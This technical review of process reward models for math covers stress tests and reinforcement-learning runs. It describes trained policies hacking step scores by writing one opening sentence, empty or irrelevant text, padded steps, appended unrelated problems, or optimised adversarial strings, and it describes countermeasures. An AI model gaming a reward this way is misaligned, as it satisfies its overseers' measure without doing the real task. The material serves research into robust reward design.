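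Shihab and colleagues suggest that Math-Shepherd and Skywork respond to a step's absolute position. But moving a step also changes the text before it, so their test cannot separate the effect of position from that of context. More importantly for training, the test cannot show whether the changes make wrong steps look correct. A reordering might raise the score of the planted error itself, or it might raise only the scores of the sound steps around it and leave the error with the lowest score in the chain. The two cases would look the same under the mean rule, but under the minimum rule only the first would give the flawed chain a higher reward. Settling this would require a label for each step and its score before and after the change. Each corrupted chain contains one error at a known place, so the team could recover most of the labels from its existing data.

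## Changes that make a solution wrong

EST-PRM's changes don't alter a chain's label, so a large change in the score counts against the PRM. Other changes make a correct chain wrong, so its score should fall. If replacing b = 5 − 1 = 4 with b = 5 − 1 = 3 in the running example leaves the chain score unchanged, the PRM has missed the error.

### Sensitivity

Let B be a change that makes a correct chain wrong, so that Y(x) = 1 and Y(B(x)) = 0. The PRM's sensitivity to B is the fall in the chain score,

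S(x) − S(B(x)),

averaged over many chains. The imaginary PRM that gives every chain 0.9 would pass every invariance test, but its sensitivity is zero and a policy trained on its scores would learn nothing.

A nearly constant PRM is worse than an exactly constant one. If its scores vary between 0.900 and 0.902 for reasons unrelated to correctness, it still passes any invariance test with a 10% tolerance. But GRPO magnifies even these small differences, so the policy would learn from noise as strongly as from a real signal.

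*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests language software for both properties. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an invariance test makes changes that preserve the label and checks that the prediction stays the same, while a directional expectation test makes changes that should move the label in a known way.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that defences that keep a classifier's predictions steady under small changes can make it worse at noticing small changes that alter the correct class. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, found a similar tradeoff in language models that judge solutions to linear equations. These judges are not PRMs, because they return verdicts instead of scores, but their task is similar.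 A program solved equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 by valid but unfamiliar routes, such as doubling both sides first, and planted an error in two thirds of the solutions. In half of the flawed solutions, it then restored the correct final answer, which hid the error. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the reasoning.

| Judge | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed, wrong answer, rejected | Flawed, right answer, rejected |
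|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 24.4 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, fine-tuned on Gemini's explanations | 94.7 | 79.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.1 | 68.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on Gemini's explanations | 85.6 | 29.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, other fine-tuning, majority of seven verdicts | 73.3 | 91.1 | 89.2 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B accepted 93.9% of valid solutions that took the usual route but only 16.1% of those that took an unfamiliar one. Fine-tuning on explanations refined by Gemini 3 Flash raised the 16.1% to 85.6%. However, the fine-tuned judge failed to reject 89.4% of solutions with a hidden error, slightly more than the share of valid solutions it accepted, so it had become more like the PRM that gives everything 0.9. A developer who tested only valid solutions would have considered the fine-tuning a success.

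This trade-off isn't inevitable. Qwen3-14B improved on all three measures with a different fine-tuning set and a majority vote. GPT-OSS 20B lost some sensitivity to hidden errors but gained much more on valid solutions.

### PRM-BiasBench

*Reward Under Attack*, posted in March 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests PRMs for both properties. Its benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, alters chains from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four of the changes should preserve the meaning, and the paper classes the other four as altering it.

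A language model made the edits. GPT-4o then checked that edits meant to preserve meaning kept the same operations, results and conclusion, and that the other edits contained the intended fault. People reviewed the pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5, and the team discarded pairs that failed a check.

This review depends on the PRM's own scores, which could bias the results. If a rewording accidentally breaks a solution and the PRM's score changes sharply, a reviewer sees the pair and removes it. If the score barely changes, the pair stays in and counts as evidence of invariance. Similarly, a planted fault that doesn't make the solution wrong will probably change the score very little, so nobody reviews it and it counts as a missed error. The size of the bias depends on how many mistakes GPT-4o let through.

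The table shows the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets, for two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. The examples apply each change to the small sum used throughout.

| Change | Example | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "The value of a is 2·3 = 6" | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | "To find a, we multiply 2 by 3, which gives 6" | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
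| Fewer words | "a = 6" | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | "a is 6, since 2·3 = 6" | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Altered numbers in the question | The question sets a = 2·7; the solution still uses 2·3 | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Invented assumption | "Assuming that a and b are both above 20, we continue" | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Swapped question | The question asks for the length of a rope | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
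| Removed question | The PRM sees only the solution | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Rewording and changes in length move either PRM's average score by at most 0.04. Altered numbers have the largest effect on both PRMs, although invented assumptions have nearly as large an effect on Qwen's scores. The PRMs differ most on invented assumptions, which lower the average score by 0.78 with Qwen and only 0.15 with Skywork. The standard deviation of Skywork's falls is twice their average, so its scores probably fell sharply for some of these chains and barely changed for many others.

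Part of that difference may come from how the paper combines each PRM's step scores into a chain score. It uses the minimum for Qwen and implies that Skywork's rule is different. If one step in a ten-step chain falls from 0.95 to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.95, the minimum falls by 0.90 but the mean by only 0.09. Two PRMs that reacted identically to the faulty step could therefore appear to have very different sensitivities.

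Of the four changes, only the invented assumption puts an error inside the chain. The other three alter or remove the question, so the benchmark contains no planted arithmetic slips or misapplied theorems. Qwen's large drop on invented assumptions is consistent with its acceptance of 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, because the errors there are more varied and some are merely redundant steps.

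### Swapped and missing questions

*Reward Under Attack* is inconsistent about swapped questions. According to its text, Qwen catches some errors in reasoning but misses solutions that don't belong to the question, and Skywork does the opposite. In the table, however, Qwen's score falls more on average than Skywork's, by 0.32 against 0.20. Similarly, a caption lists invented assumptions as a fault that Qwen misses, although its score falls by 0.78. The paper's lay summary on the ICML site mentions neither result, so it doesn't settle which version is right.

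The numbers support half of the claim about mismatched questions. Scores cannot go below 0, so an average drop of 0.85 means the starting average was at least 0.85. If the team used the same chains for each change, Qwen's average after a swap was at least 0.85 − 0.32 = 0.53, above the common acceptance threshold of 0.5. Qwen therefore gave fairly high scores to many solutions to the wrong problem. By the same reasoning, its average after an invented assumption was between 0.07 and 0.22.

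The scores do not support the other half, that Skywork detects these mismatches. Its score fell by 0.20 when the question was replaced with a different one and by 0.20 when the question was removed. Qwen's score fell by 0.25 more with the wrong question than with no question. Skywork's two drops may be equal partly because of rounding, since all four of its averages for the meaning-altering changes are multiples of 0.05. Even so, these figures give no reason to think that Skywork detects mismatches better than Qwen does.

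This mismatch matters for training because a policy can create it by writing a clean solution to an easier problem than the one asked. A PRM that scores such a solution at 0.53, and an attempt at the original problem with a visible error at 0.10, would reward the policy for switching problems.

The effect of deleting the question is harder to interpret, because the solution doesn't become wrong and a reader can often reconstruct the problem from the steps. A small fall such as Qwen's 0.07 may be reasonable, so this change is a poor test of sensitivity.

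### The "fluency detector" claim

*Reward Under Attack* concludes that current PRMs are closer to "fluency detectors" than to checkers of reasoning. The results on altered numbers are hard to reconcile with this. That test changes only the question and leaves the solution identical, so a PRM that scored fluency alone would return nearly the same number, but Qwen's score fell by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. An invented assumption also reads smoothly, yet it lowered Qwen's score by 0.78. It lowered Skywork's by only 0.15, so "fluency detector" is a more plausible description of Skywork.

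Stable scores under rewording don't support the claim either, because the reworded chains are still fluent. Scores would stay the same whether a PRM measured only fluency or only correctness. A test that distinguishes the two needs correct solutions in clumsy prose as well as wrong solutions in good prose, and PRM-BiasBench has no deliberately clumsy versions. If clumsy prose lowered a correct chain's score as much as an invented assumption does, that would be good evidence that the PRM relies on fluency.

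Another way to control for fluency is to word both versions in the same way. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a language model uses the same procedure to turn the facts, rules and conclusions of correct and erroneous chains into natural language, so the paired chains differ mainly in the intended fault. The pairs are meant for supervising PRMs, but the design would also suit a stress test.

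An earlier version of *Reward Under Attack*, from 2025, makes a narrower claim that fits the numbers better, which is that PRMs can miss logical errors when a solution keeps a fluent structure, and that how often they do so varies. The stronger wording in 2026 also draws on the paper's training runs, in which policies earned high scores with hardly any right answers, but this can happen for many reasons besides fluency. The paper also found that text optimised against a PRM can raise the scores of invalid solutions, so small average changes under ordinary edits do not rule out large weaknesses elsewhere.

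Agrawal and colleagues also write that PRMs tend to reward fluency and local plausibility, and they attribute this to unbalanced training labels. But a PRM may also accept a wrong step because it can't do the mathematics, and a false-acceptance rate doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Consistency and causality

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models score solutions on their coherence rather than on whether their reasoning solves the problem. They tested two Skywork PRMs and two RLHFlow reward models, one of which was an outcome reward model, but no Qwen PRM. For each problem, they took 32 solutions, removed or altered parts of the input, and measured the absolute change in the score.

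For the smaller Skywork PRM, Xu and colleagues found that removing the question changed the scores least, swapping it for another question changed them more, and replacing its numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. They plot absolute changes, so their figures don't show whether the scores rose or fell. The direction matters because changing the question's numbers should lower the scores. PRM-BiasBench reports the same order for Qwen, whose scores fell by 0.07, 0.32 and 0.85.

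They also tested how well PRMs chose among solutions when given the altered inputs. The table gives final-answer accuracy in per cent, averaged over MATH-500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. In the Skywork column, the 7-billion-parameter PRM chose among 16 solutions by a Qwen model. In the RLHFlow column, a PRM chose among 8 solutions by a small Llama model. Two of the published Skywork averages don't match the results for the individual test sets, so the column uses recalculated ones.

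| What the PRM sees | Skywork | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|
| No PRM, single attempt | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 67.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps missing | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 29.7 |
| Solution with another question | 64.5 | 23.2 |

When the question was removed, RLHFlow's PRM kept about three quarters of its gain over a single attempt, and Skywork's kept nearly all of a much smaller gain. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models don't need to understand the problem. A simpler explanation is that much of the useful information is in the solution. All the candidates answer the same question, many restate its numbers, and a slip such as 5 − 1 = 3 is visible without the question. A PRM needs the question only to catch a solution that misreads it, such as one that computes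 5 − 2 where the problem has 5 − 1. Such cases may account for part of the gain that RLHFlow's PRM lost.

When the question was replaced with a different one, selection with either PRM was no better than a single attempt. A perfect PRM would do the same, although the paper presents this as a weakness. Every candidate is wrong for the new question, so a perfect PRM would reject them all and have no basis for choosing between them. The result does show that these PRMs take the question into account when there is one, which is hard to reconcile with reading the paper's title to mean that the question hardly matters.

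These tests also change consistency and correctness together. When the numbers in the question change, the solution becomes both inconsistent with the question and wrong, so a lower score could reflect either. A chain that is consistent but wrong, such as one that computes b = 3 and then carries the value through to 9, would help separate the two. Natural errors in ProcessBench are often of this kind, and the Skywork PRM located 61.8% of first errors there on grade-school problems but only 17.9% on one set of olympiad problems. It was evidently doing more than checking for coherence on the grade-school problems, but the description by Xu and colleagues may be roughly right for the olympiad problems.

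### Why Qwen looks stable here and inflates in EST-PRM

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores hardly changed when PRM-BiasBench reworded or lengthened reasoning chains, but when EST-PRM added restatements, the scores of 47.6% of chains rose by more than 10%. These results are compatible because the two tests make different changes and measure the effects differently.

PRM-BiasBench lengthens or shortens an existing step, while EST-PRM inserts new steps, which get their own scores. PRM-BiasBench then takes Qwen's lowest step score, and Shihab and colleagues take the mean. Suppose the steps in a chain score 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95. Suppose also that rewording lowers each score by 0.01, and that an inserted restatement scores 0.95 without changing the other scores.

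| Version of the chain | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Every step reworded | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Two restatements added | 0.10 | 0.78 |

The same PRM looks stable in three of the four comparisons with the original. Its score is inflated only when new steps are combined with the mean, where it rises by 17% in this case. EST-PRM tests this combination.

The two papers also measure score changes differently. PRM-BiasBench averages them, so rises and falls cancel out, while EST-PRM reports an inflation rate, the share of chains whose score rises by more than a tenth of its starting value. If one chain's score goes from 0.40 to 0.46 and another's from 0.90 to 0.84, the average change is zero but the inflation rate is 50%.

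But this probably explains little of the gap for Qwen, because its changes under rewording were small as well as balanced. Their standard deviation was 0.03, and a rise of 0.03 counts as inflation only for a chain that starts below 0.30. The average starting score was at least 0.85, so at most about a fifth of the chains could have started that low. The high starting scores also left little room for any change to raise a chain's score. Half of EST-PRM's chains contained a planted error, and those that started with lower scores had more room to rise.

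"Reordering" also means different things in different tests. PRM-BiasBench reorders the clauses within a single step, and Skywork's average score falls by 0.02. EST-PRM reorders whole steps, which changes the text preceding each step when the PRM scores it, and 30.2% of the chains scored by its Skywork PRM rose by more than 10%. The 2025 version of *Reward Under Attack* states that PRMs are generally robust to superficial edits. On this evidence, that claim holds for edits within steps. Scoring both sets of changes on the same chains, once with the minimum and once with the mean, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the new steps and how much from the aggregation rule.

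## Training a model on step scores

A stress test covers only the alterations its designer chose. In reinforcement learning, random sampling from the policy produces the altered chains, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more common. A scoring error that affects one chain in 10,000 before training can therefore affect most chains afterwards. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises this way without improvement in what it was meant to measure.

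### Why a small average error is not enough

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The standard evidence for learned rewards comes from experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) on models that score whole responses. *Reward Under Attack* summarises these experiments as showing that a policy optimising a learned reward eventually gets worse at the true objective, and that a larger reward model delays this decline without preventing it.

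This can happen with a very accurate PRM. Suppose a policy writes only an opening sentence once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise writes correct and flawed chains about equally often. The PRM scores correct chains 0.80, flawed chains 0.40 and the lone opening sentence 1.00, because the sentence contains no mistake. Among complete chains, this PRM ranks every correct one above every flawed one, and a test set of 1,000 chains has only about a 10% chance of containing any of the single-sentence outputs.

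If training uses the same penalised objective as in the discussion of PRISM, the share of each kind of chain in the optimal policy is proportional to

original share × exp(score/λ).

A smaller λ, the penalty's weight, means more optimisation pressure.

| Penalty weight λ | Average score | Correct chains | Empty chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 98% | 0.1% |
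| 0.05 | 0.80 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.001% | over 99.99% |

The average score climbs throughout, while accuracy rises to 99% and then collapses. The PRM's error on the original chains is the same in every row, so low test error does not guarantee low regret, which is the accuracy lost compared with the best policy that training could have reached. Accuracy is high at λ = 0.05 but collapses at λ = 0.01, and a developer probably couldn't tell from the test set where the decline begins.

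Real training approaches this optimum gradually, and it can reinforce only the chains the policy writes. With 512 chains per update, a chain that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts turns up about once every 20 updates. A run can therefore look healthy for some time and then change quickly.

### Two collapses on competition problems

*Reward Under Attack* used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students. In one run, the only reward was the last step's score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. In the other, it was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

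With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no error to penalise. Under the minimum rule, adding a step could lower the reward but never raise it. In the running example, the lowest step score in the correct chain is 0.60, so an opening sentence scored 0.98 would earn a higher reward than the complete solution.

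To find out what the policy had learned from Skywork, the team reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The original policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's scored 0.641, and the reworded versions scored 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain from training, or 43%. The paper attributes this share to style and the remaining 57% to content.

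Reward hacking may account for more of the gain than the 43% attributed to style. Accuracy stayed near zero during training, so there is little reason to think that the other 57% reflects better reasoning. The policy may have learned to write elaborate but flawed mathematics, which would still score well after rewording. The calculation also lacks a control, because the team didn't reword the original policy's chains. If rewording alone lowers scores by 0.02, as it did on average for the larger Skywork PRM on ordinary chains, the share due to style falls to about 38%.

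The same comparison casts doubt on invariance tests done before training. Rewording caused a drop of 0.02 for the larger Skywork PRM on ordinary chains, but a drop of 0.169 for the smaller one on chains from a policy trained to maximize its scores. The PRMs' different sizes may explain some of this gap. Still, the gap is what one would expect if training had selected wordings that the PRM overrates.

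A serious objection to both runs is that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solves very few AIME problems. If each chain has a 2% chance of being correct and the policy writes eight per problem, about 85% of the groups (0.98⁸) contain no correct chain, and even a perfect answer check would give no signal in them. *Reward Under Attack* has no run with an answer check for comparison, so the flat accuracy doesn't show that the PRM kept the policy from improving. But the objection doesn't explain the rising reward, because a reliable PRM would have kept giving wrong chains low scores, however few correct ones there were. The runs are therefore good evidence that the scores stopped tracking correctness, but weak evidence about training on problems that the policy can sometimes solve.

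The paper also reports a direct search for text that raises a PRM's score, but the result for Qwen was a poor guide to what happened in training. The team optimised strings of up to 100 tokens to add to eight flawed solutions, then tested the strings on eight new ones. The longest string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score on the new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924 but lowered Qwen's from 0.287 to 0.245. The paper concludes that Qwen resists this kind of optimisation entirely, yet the policy trained on Qwen's scores collapsed within 100 steps. The policy could omit the flawed solution, while the search had to keep it. Even on the solutions used for the search, the added text lowered Qwen's score from 0.658 to 0.437. Because the search did worse than adding no text, it probably missed whatever weakness Qwen has, and its failure is little evidence that Qwen is robust.

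### How the reward formula determines the shortcut

Shortcuts depend both on the PRM's errors and on the formula that turns its output into a reward. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested four formulas with the same 14-billion-parameter generative PRM, which writes a rationale for each step, judges the step correct or incorrect, and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. A larger language model labeled the PRM's training data by checking each solution 16 times, without seeing reference answers, and taking a majority vote on every step. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the team first taught to mark its steps with tags.

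One formula mixed the share of accepted steps with the final verdict:

R = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y,

where the PRM accepts k of the n steps, and y is 1 if it accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. The policy responded by writing more and more steps. In one example, it solved a problem in 19 steps early in training and needed 39 steps later, with the same correct answer.

The share k/n is a mean, so true but trivial steps dilute a wrong one, as EST-PRM's restatements do. A solution with one rejected step gets k/n = 0.67 if it has three steps and 0.92 if it has twelve. The weight of 0.4 limits the effect of this difference less than it seems to. If the PRM rejects both solutions overall, their rewards are 0.27 and 0.37, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1 and +1 in a group of two.

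Another formula pushed the policy the opposite way, towards putting the entire solution in a single step. In a solution with n steps, it gives each accepted step 1/n and each rejected step −1/n, so a fully accepted solution totals 1 whatever its length. It then normalizes each step reward by subtracting the group's average step reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Each step is credited with the sum of the normalized rewards from that step to the end.

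Suppose a group contains two fully accepted solutions, one with a single step and one with four. The step rewards are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The single step gets (1 − 0.4)/0.3 = +2. Each step in the other solution contributes −0.5, and the first gets the sum of all four, −2. Training therefore favours one correct solution and discourages the other solely because of how they are divided into steps. This preference for a single step comes from subtracting the mean once per step. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to the division by n, but that division leaves the two solutions with equal total rewards. Their full formula gives the step rewards a weight of 0.2 and the final verdict a weight of 0.8, but when all the verdicts in a group agree, the step rewards alone again determine the training signal.

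The third formula, Selective Advantage, uses the final verdict to decide whether to encourage or discourage a solution, but cancels the update for steps whose own verdict differs. In a rejected solution, it penalises only the rejected steps. Solutions grew longer with this formula too. If the PRM flags one step in a rejected solution, splitting the rest into more steps does not increase the penalty, and the PRM also found fewer errors in long solutions. The team countered this growth with a penalty on steps, and Selective Advantage then apparently gave the highest accuracy of the four formulas.

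The simplest formula rewards only the final verdict, and the policy found a way to exploit it too. It attempted the assigned problem and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case it gave 2.5 as the answer to a problem whose answer is 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward. The training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward unless a solution had exactly one answer section and one boxed answer, with no text after the answer.

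With those rules in place, the final verdict worked better than a check against the true answers. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 after training.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PRM's final verdict, with written rationales | 41.1 |
| Selective Advantage, same PRM | 44.0 |
| Check against the true answer | 38.0 |
| Final verdict of a PRM without rationales | 34.0 |
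| Final verdict of a model that judges only the answer | 33.5 |
| Random | 29.7 |

Each year's AIME test set has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises a single-attempt score by 3.3 points. Averaging 16 attempts per problem gives a steadier comparison, and the model trained with the PRM with rationales still scores higher than the one trained with the answer check, 26.7% to 22.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2025.

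This is the best evidence so far that training can succeed when it relies on a PRM without an answer check. But in the 41.1% run the policy never received a step score, because the reward was a single verdict on the whole solution. The PRM was also twice the size of the policy, and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response restricted how much the policy could pad its solutions.

The result also weakens the case for choosing a reward by its benchmark score. The PRM without rationales had a higher F1 on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7), but the model trained with its verdicts was seven points less accurate.

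### Summing the scores or taking the minimum

Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the sum of all the rewards that follow it. For step scores, the credit for step i is

G_i = r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_n,

sometimes with a discount on later rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, replaces it with the lowest score from step i onwards. Steps after the worst one get no credit or blame.

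Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The table shows the flawed chain from the running example with an opening announcement added. The scores are invented.

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We first find a and b" | +0.9 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| a = 2·3 = 6 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| b = 5 − 1 = 3 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| a + b = 9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

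When the reward is the sum of the step scores, training encourages the announcement and discourages all the mathematics, including the correct step. A policy that writes ten announcements instead of solving the problem would receive a total of 9. If the minimum step score is used instead, such a policy cannot receive more than 0.9, however many announcements it writes.

Cheng and colleagues found that policies trained with the sum of step scores as the reward learned to plan without solving. In one nine-step solution they report, the first three steps only plan. The sum gives the first step a credit of +2.54, even though several later steps are wrong, while a softened minimum gives it −0.14.

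To apply the minimum without rewriting the training code, PURE transforms each score before summing:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, the step b = 3 gets over 99% of the weight in the table, and the sum of the transformed scores almost equals the lowest score.

The change loses some of the precision that makes PRMs attractive. PURE penalizes the correct step a = 6 and the error that follows it equally, much as an outcome reward would. It still provides a signal without a reference answer and does not penalize steps after the worst one.

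Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. Training collapsed by training step 25 when it used the sum of the step scores. Using the minimum instead kept training stable for over 200 training steps, and the model reached the same accuracy as one trained with an answer check in about 30% as many. Its best checkpoint averaged 49.3% on five test sets, compared with 48.3% for the model trained with the answer check.

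At training step 270, the PRM reward rose and accuracy dropped sharply. Every run that relied only on the PRM eventually failed, so the 49.3% is for the policy before it failed. The failed policies wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't reflect whether a solution follows. The policy in *Reward Under Attack* exploited the same weakness by writing a single opening sentence. Taking the minimum step score removes the incentive to pad a solution but leaves an incentive to stop early.

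The choice of baseline caused another failure. One version of PURE subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions once per step, and the policy learned to write a single very long step. The same bias led ScalePRM's policy to produce single-step answers. Subtracting a baseline for each token, scaled by the maximum response length, avoided this bias.

### Adding an answer check

Cheng and colleagues also gave reference answers for a random tenth of the problems and added 1 to the reward whenever the answer was right. This mixed reward prevented the collapse at step 270 and raised the average to 53.3%. That is 5 points higher than with the answer check alone, but 4.5 of those points come from nine extra correct answers on AMC23, a 40-problem competition set. On the other four test sets, the average was 46.0% with the mixed reward and 45.3% with the answer check. The gains were more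 evenly spread for a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter policy, which reached 47.6% with the mixed reward and 43.8% with the answer check. The experiment is stronger evidence that the mixed reward stabilised training than that it produced a much better policy.

Even the mixture failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check. The policy learned to repeat itself within five updates, and training collapsed. The PRM could in principle have caught the repetition but did not, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the lack of such text in its training data.

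Gadetsky and colleagues then repeated the PURE experiments and found that adding answers did not reliably help. They used two PRMs built from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, while the other, uPRM, learned instead from the probabilities the base model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks placed after each step. They ran each combination three times.

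| Policy | PRM trained on human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked in under 50 updates | No hacking in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred updates | No hacking in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked after about 30 updates | Hacked after about 100 updates |

The PRM trained on human labels still led to reward hacking in all three policies when a tenth of the problems had an answer check. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the hacking began earlier than it did without the answer check.

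One explanation is that having reference answers for a tenth of the problems is too little. The policy can't tell which problems have them, so training favors the responses with the highest average reward over all the problems. A check worth 1 on a tenth of the problems adds only 0.1 times the policy's accuracy to that average. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the PRM trained on human labels gave empty responses a reward of about 0.65. Suppose honest solutions received 0.40 from the PRM and were right 70% of the time. Their average reward would be 0.40 + 0.07 = 0.47, well below 0.65. The developer would need answers for more than about 36% of the problems to give honest solutions the higher average reward. Once every response in a group is empty, they all fail the answer check, so the check gives no signal that would move the policy back toward honest solutions.

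By this reasoning, whether a given amount of checking is enough depends on how much the PRM over-rewards the shortcut. The two teams used different PRMs, which may explain why the same mixture worked for Cheng and colleagues. Their PRM-only runs are harder to compare, because Gadetsky and colleagues used twice the learning rate that Cheng and colleagues did. Both teams used the same rate for the mixture, so the learning rate can't explain why they disagree about adding answers.

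The kind of labels mattered. Where uPRM failed, the policy wrote one correct opening step, such as splitting an absolute-value equation into its two cases, and stopped. The PRM gave these fragments rewards between 0.94 and 0.99. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM with ordinary supervision, using uPRM's judgements instead of the human labels. The empty responses disappeared, and the policy wrote a full solution as one long step. This is still reward hacking, because it leaves the PRM only one step to score, but the policy at least attempts the problem. The test used only one policy and doesn't show why a PRM trained on the human labels scores empty text so highly.

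### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

A stricter arrangement gives the answer check priority. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM only for groups in which every solution fails the check. If some solutions are right and others wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO with the answer reward. Groups with no right solution can be common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy got no solution right on 45.6% of the prompts from MATH and 82.9% of those from a harder set, DAPO-MATH.

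They tested this gate and the step-level credit separately and together to isolate the effect of each. The table gives averages over six mathematics test sets, calculated from the published scores. The PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7 |
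| Step-level credit only | 21.7 |
| Step-level credit, with the gate (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the gate. Adding it to the simple product of step scores raises accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, and the more elaborate credit then adds about one point. The abstract reports a 20% gain over GRPO, which is an average of the relative gains on the test sets. In percentage points, the gain is 3.0. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the claimed gain is 12%, as accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. About 70% of that claimed gain comes from solving one more AIME problem out of 30.

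PRISM's 11-point lead on GSM8K probably reflects less damage from training rather than more improvement. The six scores published for the same PRM in the PRISM comparison match, to two decimal places, the six behind the row for the product of step scores alone, so they probably come from the same run. The policy from that run scored 40 points lower on GSM8K than the one trained with the answer check.

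The damage can be much smaller. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 40.9% when trained only on the product of the step scores, 1.1 points below its average with the answer check. The choice of PRM also mattered. With Math-Shepherd as the only reward, a policy that appears from its scores to be the smaller one reached 36.2% on MATH-500, compared with 14.2% with the Qwen PRM, even though the Qwen PRM is much better at finding errors on ProcessBench. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the damage depends on the worst error in the PRM's scores that the policy can find, and hardly at all on the average error.

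When every answer in a group is wrong, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step on. Cheng and colleagues blame this sum for reward hacking. Agrawal, Liu and Huang argue that standardising the credits makes them harder to exploit. They prove that multiplying every credit in the group by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every credit, doesn't change the advantages.

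The proof doesn't cover the equally simple case in which the PRM overrates every step by 0.1. The first step of a ten-step chain then gains 1.0 in credit, while the only step of a one-step chain gains 0.1, so longer chains would benefit. Standard GRPO also has the proven property when it uses chain scores, so the property can't explain why training on chain scores went so badly. The method's safety probably comes mainly from the gate, which keeps the PRM's scores from outweighing a correct answer.

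The gate also leaves the hardest problems to the PRM, where its scores are least reliable. In Agrawal, Liu and Huang's plots, the PRM separates right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 and much less well on DAPO-MATH. They checked for exploitation by scoring solutions to hard problems with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, that was not used in training. The policy trained on step scores alone averaged 0.51 from the Qwen PRM and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies solved under 2% of these problems, so the first policy's much higher Qwen scores did not come from right answers.

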